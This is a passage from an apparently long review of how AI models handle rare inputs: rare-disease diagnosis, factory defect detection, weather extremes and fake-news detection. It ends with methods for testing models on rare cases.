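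In the harder task, RaDaR led the next best model by 1.07% for diseases that affect 1 to 5 in 10,000 people and by 6.90% for those that affect 1 in 1,000,000. These figures are probably percentage points, since its overall lead was 4.1 points.

RaDaR's lead is larger on the rarest diseases, but RaDaR could still do poorly on them, because the lead only measures how much worse the other models do. Suppose RaDaR scored 50% on the more common group and the next-best model scored 48.93%, while on the rarest group they scored 30% and 23.10%. The leads would be the same as those reported, even though RaDaR's accuracy had dropped by 20 percentage points.

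The study also has no common diseases for comparison. The European Union counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than 5 in 10,000 people, so even the more common group contains only rare diseases. RaDaR's advantage depended on the task. When the records included decisive evidence, it did about as well as gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1, another large general model, and did not lead in every group.

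An experiment with artificial training cases gives better evidence that specialised training can narrow the gap. For each case, Chen and colleagues drew symptoms of a disease from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, choosing frequent symptoms more often. They replaced some symptoms with vaguer terms, added a few from similar diseases and sometimes left some out, as real records do. GPT-4o then wrote a patient's story from the symptoms without the disease's name, and corrected any mistakes once it had the name.

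The researchers trained a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model on real cases alone and on real cases plus these artificial ones. For diseases with no real training cases, adding the artificial cases raised accuracy by 7.3 points. The gain was smaller for diseases with more real cases, so the accuracy gap between well-documented and poorly documented diseases narrowed. Unlike a lead over rival models, this comparison measures how much accuracy changed within each group of diseases.

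The method still depends on someone having described the disease. Real training cases covered only 3.5% of diseases with a prevalence below 1 in 1,000,000, and adding the artificial cases raised this to 32.8%. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases are missing from RaDaR's training data.

A model trained only on artificial cases also did better than the original model on diseases for which the researchers could not create any artificial cases, although it was less accurate on them than on the others. It may have learned a way of reasoning that works for new diseases. Or the original model may already have contained some information about these diseases, and the training may have led it to use that information.

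Adding more artificial cases raised accuracy, but with diminishing returns. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of artificial cases per disease, n, from 1 to 30, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to n^0.082. Doubling n therefore multiplies accuracy by about 1.06, which would raise 39% to about 41%.

Private hospital records are a safer test than the published cases, which may have been in the original model's training data. At the largest of four centres, RaDaR's accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 62.1% for gpt-oss-120b, but RaDaR's accuracy fell to 35.1% when it received only a list of symptoms extracted from the records. How a case is presented can therefore matter much more than which model is used.

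### Whether RaDaR helps doctors

Chen and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, and 76 of the physicians finished. Each physician diagnosed five rare-disease cases alone, then tried again with access to internet search. One group could also use RaDaR, while the other could not use any language model.

| | Internet only (40 physicians) | Internet and RaDaR (36 physicians) |
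|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

Accuracy with help differed by 21.4 points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7). This is strong evidence that RaDaR helps physicians who would otherwise have only a search engine, but weaker evidence that specialised training helps, because nobody in the trial used a general language model. gpt-oss-120b might have helped the physicians nearly as much, since it came within 5 points of RaDaR on records from the hospital that supplied the trial's cases.

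The physicians' accuracy of about 12% without help confirms that the cases were hard for people. But the trial included no common diseases, so it can't show whether the physicians found rare diseases harder than common ones. It also can't show whether RaDaR would lead physicians to suspect rare diseases in patients who have common ones. This is a risk for a model trained only on rare diseases, especially in an ordinary clinic, where most patients don't have a rare disease.

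Physicians using RaDaR made fewer mistakes, but they were highly confident in about two-thirds of the mistakes they made. This is worrying because a physician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order another test or refer the patient to a specialist.

Chen and colleagues also reviewed the records of 113 patients who had waited for a diagnosis. RaDaR named the right disease before the physicians first suspected it in 61% of cases, at the same visit in 26%, and not at all in 13%. On average, this could have shortened the wait by 1.9 months. However, RaDaR could suggest up to ten diseases at every visit, and all the patients had a rare disease. The study therefore doesn't measure how many unnecessary tests those suggestions would have caused in patients without one.

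### Looking diseases up

Looking up rare diseases, which improved diagnosis on NOVA, also helps models in other tests. Wang, Ran and colleagues gave five small open models 1,360 exam questions about 205 rare diseases (*Assessing and Enhancing Large Language Models in Rare Disease Question-answering*, 2024). Passages from a rare-disease database raised the models' average accuracy from 52.8% to 60.9%. The 60.9% is probably optimistic, because the search method used seems to rely on labels that identify the disease in each question. With ordinary search methods, the best average was 58.5%.

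Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, report larger gains with liteOdyssey, a system in which a general language model follows written diagnostic instructions and consults public medical databases. The researchers based the first instructions on an expert's way of working, then improved them using 50 cases, without retraining the model. One model followed the instructions, another criticised the result, and clinicians decided which changes to accept.

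On 1,243 published cases, GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first 59.3% of the time with liteOdyssey and 26.5% from memory alone. The gain was about as large on diseases absent from the 50 development cases, so its instructions did more than supply answers to those cases.

One of the two collections of cases, PhenoPacket Store, also lets us compare well-documented and poorly documented diseases. Some of its diseases have no match in Orphanet, often because researchers described them only recently:

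| Cases in PhenoPacket Store | From memory | With liteOdyssey |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 22.9% | 59.6% |
| Diseases with no match in Orphanet | 10.7% | 60.7% |

Answering from memory, GPT-5.4 scored 12 points lower on the unmatched diseases than on the whole collection. With liteOdyssey, the gap disappeared. This is much better evidence than a lead over rival models, because it compares the same model on both groups of diseases. Looking things up also made the choice of model less important. With liteOdyssey, a small model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time reached 57.2% on this collection.

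Still, a disease with no match in Orphanet is not necessarily rarer than the others. The cases in PhenoPacket Store also come from published studies. Unless the system blocks it, a search could therefore find the paper about the patient being diagnosed, which would not exist for a new patient at a hospital.

The gain was far smaller for patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose illness remains unexplained after standard tests. Nguyen and colleagues used the records of 515 patients whom the network had eventually diagnosed. After they adapted the instructions using 50 of these patients, GPT-5.3 ranked the right disease first in 20.4% of all cases, compared with 16.7% when it answered from memory, a difference of about 19 patients. Among the 465 patients not used to adapt the instructions, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 19.1%.

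The low scores can't be attributed to rarity alone, because standard care had failed to diagnose any of these patients. Many also had unusual symptoms or problems in several organs, which would make even a common disease hard to recognise. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would need to include patients with common diseases that standard care had also missed.

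## Evidence from factories, roads, weather and news

Researchers in other fields also struggle to separate rarity from everything else that makes a case hard. But some of their tests include details such as a photograph's lighting, a place's temperature record or a news story's subject, which let us rule out some explanations for a low score.

### Factory inspection

Factories use cameras to find faulty products. Faults are rare and varied, so developers usually train detectors only on images of good products, just as some brain-scan detectors are trained only on healthy scans. In their survey *Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection*, Ren, Tang and colleagues (2025) consider foundation models particularly well suited to such work because these models capture complex patterns and can take on a new task from written instructions.

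The standard test is MVTec AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of object and material. According to *Neural-Collapse-guided Task-Free Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026), its 1,258 faulty images cover 73 types of defect, such as scratches and dents. That is far more than the two diseases in the brain benchmark of Gutbrod and colleagues, but only about five for each kind of object or material. Leading methods now reach an AUROC above 99%, so the test barely separates them.

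Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, introduced a harder collection for this reason. It has more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product, including transparent and overlapping objects, products that vary a lot even without defects, and extremely small defects. MVTec, the software company behind both collections, says the test images include lighting conditions that may be missing from the training images.

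In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) tested the same method on both collections. INP-Former uses DINOv2, a foundation model for images, to turn each patch of a photograph into a list of numbers. It then summarises the whole photograph in a few typical patterns, called prototypes, and a second network rebuilds the numbers for every patch from those prototypes. A scratch resembles none of the prototypes, so the network rebuilds its numbers badly, and the large error marks the defect.

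Liang and Osorio Rivera left DINOv2 unchanged and trained the rest of the system on defect-free products from each collection in turn. The AUROC was 99.67% on MVTec AD and 63.39% on MVTec AD 2. The lowest score for any product in MVTec AD was 97.46%, for screws, while the highest in MVTec AD 2 was 77.52%, for walnuts. The detector scored 46.06% on wall plugs, slightly worse than chance.

### Lighting, defect size and new defects

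Changed lighting explains only a small part of this drop. When Liang and Osorio Rivera used only the images with regular lighting, the average AUROC on MVTec AD 2 was 68.21%, so about 31 points of the 36-point drop remained. The average was 64.18% on underexposed images and 69.33% on overexposed ones. Each product had only 15 faulty images and 4 to 12 good ones per lighting condition, so the small differences between conditions are unreliable.

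Lighting matters more for locating a defect. The usual measure is AU-PRO, which is based on the share of each defective region that the detector marks. It averages this share over alarm thresholds, up to the one at which the detector wrongly marks a set proportion of the good pixels. Older tests set that limit at 30%, and MVTec AD 2 sets it at 5%. MVTec also provides two test sets that show the same scenes, one under regular lighting and one under varied lighting, so the difference between them isolates the effect of light:

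| Method | Image width (pixels) | AU-PRO, regular lighting | AU-PRO, varied lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | 256 | 30.8 | 19.2 |
| EfficientAD | 512 | 40.0 | 25.3 |
| PatchCore | 256 | 28.8 | 26.0 |
| PatchCore | 512 | 41.9 | 35.8 |
| INP-Former, six prototypes | 392 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| INP-Former, one prototype | 392 | 37.1 | 34.0 |

EfficientAD lost more than a third of its score when the lighting varied, while PatchCore lost 10% to 15%. MSFlow lost 51.1%, according to *SuperAD* (2025). But every method in the table scored below 42 even with regular lighting, partly because of the strict limit. With the older 30% limit, INP-Former scored 54.9 on the public test images of MVTec AD 2, compared with 95.0 on MVTec AD.

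Small defects probably explain more of the gap. Doubling the image width raised the scores of EfficientAD and PatchCore by 9 to 13 points under regular lighting, possibly because shrinking the photographs had erased fine scratches. INP-Former also missed small defects on the easier collection. Liang and Osorio Rivera found that small defects were harder to detect than large ones, although they had expected the reverse because large defects leave less of the normal product from which to form prototypes. Only 63.6% of the 250 images with the smallest defects in MVTec AD scored above a threshold set two standard deviations above the average score of good images. A detector can miss that many and still have an AUROC near 100%, because the AUROC compares images of the same product, while this threshold was the same for all 15 products.

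The study doesn't compare defects of equal size across the two collections, so it's unclear how much of the 36-point drop is due to size. It also can't isolate the effect of new types of defect, because every defect in both collections is new to INP-Former, which never trains on defects, and the products changed along with the defects. The drop is strong evidence that a near-perfect score on one factory test is a poor guide to performance on another, but not that common defects are easier to find than rare ones.

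Tuning to the old test played a small part. INP-Former's developers settled on six prototypes because more brought little improvement on the older collections. On MVTec AD 2, using a single prototype instead raised the AUROC from 63.39% to 65.75%. It also improved the AU-PRO scores on both hidden test sets, as the table shows. These results come from one training run for each setting.

### New products and warehouse goods

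Broad pre-training might be expected to help most with products that a detector has never seen. Liang and Osorio Rivera took a version of INP-Former trained on a different collection of factory images, Real-IAD, and applied it to two others without further training:

| Training on the new collection | MVTec AD, AUROC | VisA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.15% | 51.47% |
| About 5% of the model's parameters | 98.16% | 94.44% |
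| All parameters except DINOv2's | 99.67% | 98.90% |

A modest amount of training on defect-free examples of the new products recovered most of the performance. Without it, the detector performed close to chance on VisA, even though DINOv2 had been trained on a very wide range of images. This is understandable, since training on images in general doesn't teach a detector what a particular circuit board should look like.

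Warehouses make it hard to supply such examples. Höfer, Henning and colleagues (2025), in *Kaputt*, collected 238,421 images of 48,376 different items handled by Amazon, most of which pass through only a few times. The items lie in random positions, and the damage ranges from small dents to spilled powder. Höfer and colleagues tested foundation models directly, as well as networks that they trained on labelled damage:

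| Model | Examples from the warehouse | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 56.05% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Five damaged items | 56.96% |
| PatchCore, pre-trained on ImageNet | One to three reference images of each item | 54.69% |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet | Full training set | 88.36% |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained as DINOv2 | Full training set | 94.27% |
| Vision transformer | Training set with 1% damaged items | 74.4% |

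CLIP and Claude were only slightly better than chance. CLIP sometimes seemed to respond to the words printed on a package. The vision-language models detected obvious damage but missed subtle faults, and PatchCore flagged new positions and packaging as damage. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current vision-language models. They are still evidence against the idea that a foundation model needs only an instruction to inspect products well.

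The last three rows fit the earlier evidence that accuracy depends heavily on how many examples of a concept a model has learned from. Höfer and colleagues report that even the best network struggled with subtle faults, missing units and rare kinds of damage such as spills. They don't give a score for each kind, and spills can be hard to detect for reasons other than rarity. In one photograph, a pack of detergent looks intact and the only sign of damage is some powder on the tray beside it.

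### Record heat

Weather forecasting involves a different kind of unusual input. Physical models use equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how the weather will develop. AI models instead learn to predict it from decades of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather. They are now often more accurate than physical models on average. These AI models are not foundation models as usually defined, because they learn from one kind of data for one purpose.

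Developers can improve a model on a rare disease by finding more examples, but they cannot collect examples of record-breaking temperatures in advance. A weather model trained on temperatures up to 40 °C must extrapolate to forecast 41 °C. It may do this well, because weather at 41 °C develops much as it does at 40 °C, whereas a new disease need not resemble any known one. But training never corrected the model's mistakes at 41 °C, and a flexible network can behave badly there. A physical model has an advantage in principle because its main equations still apply.

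Many weather records are new only for one place. London first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but a model trained on global data had examples of such heat from many other cities. To forecast it in London, the model had to apply what it learned elsewhere, which is easier than extrapolating beyond anything recorded on Earth.

Studies of these records disagree. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared AI and physical models worldwide in a 2026 article in *Science Advances*. They found that the AI models underestimated how often temperature and wind records occurred and how extreme they were, especially for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) that this comparison was unfair.

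Their objection is that the AI models in such comparisons mostly give a single forecast, and developers train them to make the squared error small. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 35 °C and a 10% chance of 42 °C. The best single forecast is then

0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 42 = 35.7 °C

Such a model would never forecast a record of 40 °C here, even if its estimate of the risk were perfect. The physical model in the comparison was one detailed simulation, which might well produce 42 °C. If researchers then look only at days when a record occurred, they favour the model whose forecasts are sometimes high.

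Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which produce many possible forecasts and so can be used to estimate probabilities, such as a 10% risk. They tested two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on temperatures over land in 2022. They compared these with the physical ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, both raw and with a standard statistical correction. They counted a temperature as a record if it was above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

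They scored the forecasts partly by the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the record happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The first two rows below show how far each model reduced the score of the raw physical ensemble three days ahead. The third row covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, and the fourth again covers three days.

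| | Raw physical | Corrected physical | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction for the hottest 10% of local temperatures | – | 11% | 23% | 16% |
| Reduction for records | – | 14% | 24% | 21% |
| Share of records above every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 9–17% | 11–21% |
| Records observed for each one forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.94–0.96 |

The AI models' advantage did not shrink for records. But like RaDaR's lead on the rarest diseases, this advantage is relative to a baseline that may itself have become worse. The raw physical ensemble did become worse, with the ratio in the last row rising from 1.14 for the hottest 10% to 1.48 for records. WeatherNext 2's ratio stayed close to 1 at every level of heat, which is more direct evidence that it did not systematically underestimate records.

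A weather service would normally correct its physical forecasts, so the corrected ensemble is the fairer comparison. It missed records entirely about as rarely as the AI models did, but WeatherNext 2 had a better Brier score on records, about 12% lower.

This is good evidence that AI models can forecast local heat records, and it largely answers the criticism of their heat forecasts. But it covers one year and does not test cold or wind. A 2022 record may also have been within the range of the training data, either because somewhere else had been hotter or because the model had trained on years after 2017.

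### Tropical cyclones

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested ensemble forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones, including their wind. They looked at how much probability each model gave to a storm's actual path. For 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 (which they call by its research name, FGN) beat the European physical ensemble on about 90%, and GenCast (the research name of WeatherGen) beat it on 78%.

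The AI models did worse on storm strength. Both tended to underestimate peak winds in the first part of the forecast, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference data. The AI models would therefore give an evacuation planner a better idea of where the storm was going, but possibly a worse idea of how strong it would be.

Global averages hide most of this, as pooled scores hid the weak datasets in the test of malicious-prompt detectors, because tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in a global climate simulation. In an earlier set of storms, from 2021 to 2023, GenCast and a third AI model, FourCastNet 3, had global errors within about 1% of each other. Around cyclones, GenCast's advantage was 3 to 5 percentage points larger. But GenCast underestimated peak winds more than FourCastNet 3 for roughly the first six days, so even a score confined to cyclones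 can hide a weakness.

Rarity may not be the main cause of the weak winds. GenCast and WeatherNext 2 first learned from ERA5, which itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Developers then trained both models on data with stronger storms, but Chalumeau and colleagues found that their forecast winds remained close to those in ERA5. The second stage of training seems not to have removed the error left by the first, and more data of the same kind would probably not correct it.

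Chalumeau and colleagues did not withhold strong storms from the training data, so their results don't show whether a model could forecast a storm stronger than any it was trained on. Sun and colleagues tested this in 2025 by withholding strong cyclones from training. Chalumeau and colleagues cite that study among those raising concern that AI forecasts depend on conditions well represented in the training data. Such dependence is compatible with good forecasts of local heat records, because those models could learn from similar heat elsewhere.

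### Fake news

Tests of fake-news detectors compare accuracy across subjects, not between common and unseen types. Weibo21, a standard test, contains 9,074 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, each with text and an image, in nine subjects. *Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one detector, MMDFND, correctly classified 88.65% of all posts, 97.37% of those about the military and only 75.00% of those about science.

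A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. Science was the smallest subject, with 236 posts, and the military was the second smallest, with 339. But MMDFND scored well above 87.20% on military posts, and 87.20% was its score on society, which had 2,615 posts.

Chance may have widened the gap. The two scores are consistent with 21 correct answers out of 28 posts on science and 37 out of 38 on the military. If the test used those numbers of posts, each science post counted for 3.6 percentage points, and the standard error of the science score was about 8 points. A gap of 22 points is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but these are the lowest and highest of nine scores, so the gap is larger than we would expect between two subjects picked in advance.

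Some detectors did well on science. EGMD, Feng and colleagues' method, scored 96.43% on science, its best subject. DAMMFND scored 94.12% on science and did worst on military posts, at 86.96%. The two had nearly the same overall accuracy, 91.63% and 91.58%, but their accuracies on their worst subjects differed by 2.7 points. The subject on which a detector did worst therefore depended on the model as well as the data.

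To find out whether the uneven number of posts was responsible, Feng and colleagues built a version with between 1,282 and 1,627 posts in each subject and trained the detectors again:

| Detector | Lowest and highest subject scores, Weibo21 | Lowest and highest, balanced version |
|---|---|---|
| MMDFND | 75.0% (science), 97.4% (military) | 89.7% (society), 93.4% (health) |
| DAMMFND | 87.0% (military), 95.4% (entertainment) | 85.0% (health), 96.7% (entertainment) |
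| EGMD | 89.7% (disaster), 96.4% (science) | 90.6% (health), 95.8% (science) |

MMDFND's range shrank from 22 points to less than 4, while DAMMFND's grew, so more examples seem to help some detectors much more than others. Part of MMDFND's improvement on science, from 75.00% to 91.10%, may come from a change in the mix of genuine and fake posts. About 61% of the science posts in Weibo21 were genuine, compared with 80% in the balanced version, so a detector that labelled every science post genuine would have improved by 19 points. Larger test sets would also reduce the differences due to chance.

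All of these detectors had trained on posts about every subject, so the results can show that an average hides weak subjects, but not how well a detector would work on a subject missing from its training data. A second experiment comes a little closer to testing that. When Feng and colleagues trained the detectors on an older Weibo collection and tested them on Weibo21, MMDFND's overall accuracy was 75.28% instead of 88.65%. Its accuracy on military posts fell from 97.37% to 70.71%, even though the older collection also had military posts.

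### Comparing the fields

The size of the gap seems to depend at least as much on what else changes as on rarity:

| Field | Model | Easier case | Harder case | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | INP-Former | 99.7% AUROC | 63.4% AUROC | Products, lighting, size of defects |
| Weather | WeatherNext 2 | 23% better than the physical ensemble on the hottest 10% | 24% better on records | Little, but the physical ensemble also got worse |
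| News | MMDFND | 97.4% accuracy on military posts | 75.0% on science | Subject, share of fake posts |

The fields can't be ranked precisely from the table because their units differ. The factory gap is the largest, but it comes from two collections that differ in almost every way. The weather comparison is the closest to a test of rarity alone, because the places, year and scoring method stay the same. It shows no loss of advantage on rare heat, but the same models have trouble with peak winds, so this result may not hold for all extremes.

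None of these comparisons involves driving. A rare object on the road, such as a fallen mattress, may also be distant or badly lit, and the factory results suggest that researchers could easily mistake the effect of such differences for an effect of rarity. A fair driving test would compare rare and common objects of similar size, at similar distances and in similar light.

Only CLIP, Claude and Pixtral, another vision-language model in the warehouse test, were foundation models used directly. INP-Former combines a foundation model with a network trained on one collection of products, and EGMD combines CLIP and other pre-trained models with a classifier trained on labelled posts. The evidence of good performance on rare events comes from the weather models, which are specialised systems trained on worldwide weather data, without broad pre-training in the usual sense.

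It is uncertain whether broader pre-training narrowed any of the gaps, because no study here changed only the breadth. In the warehouse, the network with DINOv2 pre-training beat the one pre-trained on ImageNet by 6 points, but the networks also differed in design. On MVTec AD 2, PatchCore, which typically uses ImageNet pre-training, located defects better than INP-Former did with DINOv2, but PatchCore received larger images. The clearest gains came from examples of the task itself. In the warehouse, increasing the share of damaged items in the training set from 1% to its full level raised the AUROC from 74.4% to 94.27%, more than three times the 6-point difference between the two networks.

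## How to test for weakness on rare inputs

In most comparisons of common and rare cases so far, something besides rarity changed, such as the scanner, the size of the defect or the kind of question. Testers can avoid much of this confusion, but they must make the most important choices before collecting any images.

### Choosing the types

A hospital testing a program that reads brain scans should first list the types of rare input it wants the score to cover. It might list every disease in Orphanet that meets the European Union's definition of a rare disease and can change how the brain looks on an MRI scan.

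The definition of rarity should not depend on which cases models get wrong. *Benchmarking Foundation Models on Exceptional Cases* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2024) asked models to fill in missing words in song lyrics, and counted a word as exceptional if BERT, an older language model, had failed to predict it. It also dropped a planned test of English calligraphy because newer models could read it well. Models will tend to look weak on a test built this way, whether or not its cases are rare.

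Each rare type affects few people, but together rare types can account for a large share of a model's errors. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) gives typical frequencies. About 1 person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused, and about 1 in 10,000 has organs arranged as a mirror image of the usual layout. In the earlier example of a model that was right on 90% of common cases and 40% of rare ones, rare cases made up 5% of the test but 24% of the errors. A hospital choosing a model for everyday use should therefore calculate an average that gives rare types more weight, as well as one weighted by how often each disease occurs.

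Once they have the list, testers should draw types from it at random and only then look for images. If they start from the images, diseases with large collections will dominate. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie et al., 2017) explains that when researchers sample groups first, here diseases, and then members of those groups, the uncertainty estimate has to account for the groups they didn't draw. If the hospital can't find scans of a disease it has drawn, it should report the disease as untested, since replacing it with one that is easier to find would again favour common types.

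### Keeping types hidden

The people who build or tune the model should not know which outlier types are in the final test. They need other types for tuning, such as setting the alarm threshold.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading known cases can be by giving AI agents 26 long engineering tasks, each with some cases to work on and others hidden. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, the agents' work scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones. In one task, agents had to find vibration patterns that reveal faulty bearings, and the hidden cases came from machines they had no data on. Every submission scored perfectly on the provided data, but the average score on the new machines was 33 out of 100.

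Hiding the test doesn't help if the model has already trained on the cases. Mayer and colleagues used public images, so some may have leaked into the training data. As with NOVA, leaks can't explain low scores, but they could exaggerate the gap between common and rare cases if more of the common ones leaked.

Cole and colleagues put a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, in every task file so that developers can filter the files out of their training data, but this works only if developers do so. Private scans taken after the model's training ended are safer. But outsiders can't check the labels of a private test, and developers who submit many models can still gradually tune them to the test using the scores they get back.

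### Including normal cases

A model that labels every scan abnormal will flag every rare disease, so a test needs normal scans to count false alarms. Mayer and colleagues tested whether models would flag images of typical and atypical anatomy as atypical. The models flagged most images in both groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its answers mentioned the actual variant in only 34.1% of the atypical images it flagged. Some of the typical images may have shown other abnormalities, so some of the flags on them may have been correct.

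In a small follow-up, the researchers asked three models how to manage a patient. All three were much more accurate on atypical anatomy than on typical, apparently because they tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct only for the atypical cases. Without the typical cases, the models would have looked good at recognising unusual anatomy.

### Matching common and rare cases

To isolate the effect of rarity, testers need common and rare cases that are otherwise alike, with the same task and scoring, similar scanners and images from the same source. An early example with photographs is Kattakinda and Feizi (2022), in *FOCUS*, who collected about 21,000 pictures of ten familiar objects in common and uncommon settings, such as a ship on water and a ship on grass. They mostly counted a combination as uncommon if they had found few photographs of it. The gap for a feature a,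 such as the weather, is

G(a) = accuracy when a is common − accuracy when a is uncommon

| Model | Time of day | Weather | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 points | 23 points | 20 points |
| CLIP | 0 points | 17 points | 15 points |

CLIP's gaps were smaller than ResNet-50's, which fits the earlier evidence that CLIP is more robust to natural shifts. But night, rain and snow affected CLIP to different degrees, so a single score for "uncommon settings" would have hidden these differences.

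The comparison also shows why the source of the images matters. Kattakinda and Feizi set a detector of unusual images to flag only 5% of ImageNet's test photographs. It flagged 65.2% of the FOCUS photographs of cars on streets and 73.1% of those of cars on water. By this measure, switching from ImageNet to FOCUS had a much larger effect than changing the setting from a street to water. Comparing uncommon settings in FOCUS with ordinary ImageNet photographs would have mixed the two effects.

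Even within FOCUS, the matching is imperfect. About half of the photographs with uncommon weather also have an uncommon location, compared with a quarter of the others. If the effects of weather and location add up, this difference accounts for about 4 of CLIP's 17 points on weather. A better comparison would use photographs in which only the weather is uncommon.

Mayer and colleagues matched medical images more closely. They collected 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of atypical anatomy, and asked the same 34 questions about both groups, such as how many kidneys are visible. GPT-5 was right on 79.9% of the typical images and 43.9% of the atypical ones. Some of this drop may come from guessing, since a model that always gave the usual answer regardless of the image would score 100% on typical anatomy and 0% on atypical anatomy. Models did often give the usual answer, counting two separate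 kidneys in 96% of cases where the kidneys were fused. The drop is therefore good evidence that models rely on what is usual, but it doesn't isolate how much harder rare anatomy is to see.

Many rare cases come from teaching archives, which favour striking or puzzling ones. A puzzling case can make a model look worse than it would on ordinary patients with the same disease. It helps to take the common cases from the same archive, as *GAZE* did with NOVA. However, an archive may publish a common disease only when it looks unusual, which would make the measured gap in performance between common and rare cases too small. The best remedy is to include every patient with the chosen diseases whom a hospital saw between two dates, but for very rare diseases this could take many hospitals and years.

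Labels for rare cases may also be less reliable. If 15% of the rare labels and 5% of the common ones are wrong, a perfect model will seem to do 10 points worse on rare cases. Testers can reduce this problem by using diagnoses confirmed without the image, such as by a genetic test or a biopsy, but the score then won't cover diseases that have no such test.

### Comparing the drop with a reference

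Some differences in difficulty will remain after matching. Testers can allow for them with the excess drop described earlier, which is the model's drop minus the doctors'. A non-human reference can replace the doctors, as long as it stays fixed.

Cole and colleagues used this control on a task in which agents write a procedure for designing concrete buildings. A cheaper design scores higher if it passes the structural checks. The reference was the best design known for each building. For six models, the score fell by 0.107 more than the reference's did between the provided and hidden buildings, on a scale where 1 is the highest score (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set, so the control didn't remove every difference between the two sets.

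Comparing scores with a reference can also reveal a drop that does not appear in the raw scores. The raw drop on this task averaged only 0.031 across all 14 models. The reference designs may therefore have scored higher on the hidden buildings than on the provided ones, although the two figures cover different groups of models.

For medical images, the reference could be a fixed older model or a group of doctors. It should do well on common cases, because if its accuracy there is already close to chance, it can't drop much further on rare ones.

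Comparing a model with people also helps answer the objection that humans fail on rare cases too. Three medical students took the test by Mayer and colleagues and scored 91.2% on typical images and 83.0% on atypical ones. GPT-5's score fell by 36.0 points and the students' by 8.2, so GPT-5's excess drop was 27.8 points. But these were simple questions about anatomy, and doctors' scores might fall much further when diagnosing rare diseases. Even if a model's drop is no larger than the doctors', it still matters to a hospital that wants the model to catch what its doctors miss.

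### Scoring and reporting

Each outlier type should get its own score. *Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models* (2026), a study of models that read photographs of the retina, does something close to this. It calculates an AUROC for every combination of disease and dataset, then averages them. It also averages the results for each disease across datasets, so readers can see how models do on each one.

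Giving every type equal weight can greatly change the result. When Mayer and colleagues weighted their 34 variants equally, instead of weighting each image equally, GPT-5's drop grew from 36.0 to 46.3 points. GPT-5 got every atypical image wrong for 16 of those variants.

Testers can estimate the uncertainty from how much the types' scores differ. If K types have the same number of images, and s is the standard deviation of their scores, the standard error of the average is

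SE = s/√K

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives a more general formula for groups of different sizes and recommends reporting the number of groups. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points when he grouped the questions by passage and 0.44 when he treated them as unrelated.

Mayer and colleagues instead kept the 34 questions fixed and resampled the images within each one. Their 95% interval for Gemma 3 4B on atypical images is only 4 points wide, while 100 independent answers would give an interval about 19 points wide. The narrow interval describes the model's performance on those 34 questions and doesn't show how it would do on others.

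### A worked example

Suppose a hospital can collect 300 scans of rare diseases to test a detector. The hospital doesn't know that the detector catches about 77% of cases for nine in ten rare diseases but only 10% for the rest, which we'll call the weak diseases. The detection rate averages 70% across all rare diseases, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

The hospital draws the diseases at random and must choose how many to cover. The standard errors below use the earlier variance formula.

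| | 10 diseases, 30 scans each | 30 diseases, 10 scans each | 100 diseases, 3 scans each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average | 6.8 points | 4.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Approximate 95% interval | ±15 points | ±9 points | ±6 points |
| Chance of drawing no weak disease | 35% | 4% | Below 0.01% |
| Typical number caught, weak disease | 3 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Typical number caught, other disease | 23 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 3 |

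If the hospital tests 10 diseases, it can easily recognise a weak one among them, but there is a 35% chance that it draws none. All ten diseases would then score around 77%, and the interval calculated from those scores would run from about 71% to 82%, which excludes the true average of 70%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals, including those that account for groups, can fail on small tests, and proposes a Bayesian model of the groups instead. This model may give a more accurate interval, but no calculation can identify a weak disease that the hospital never tested.

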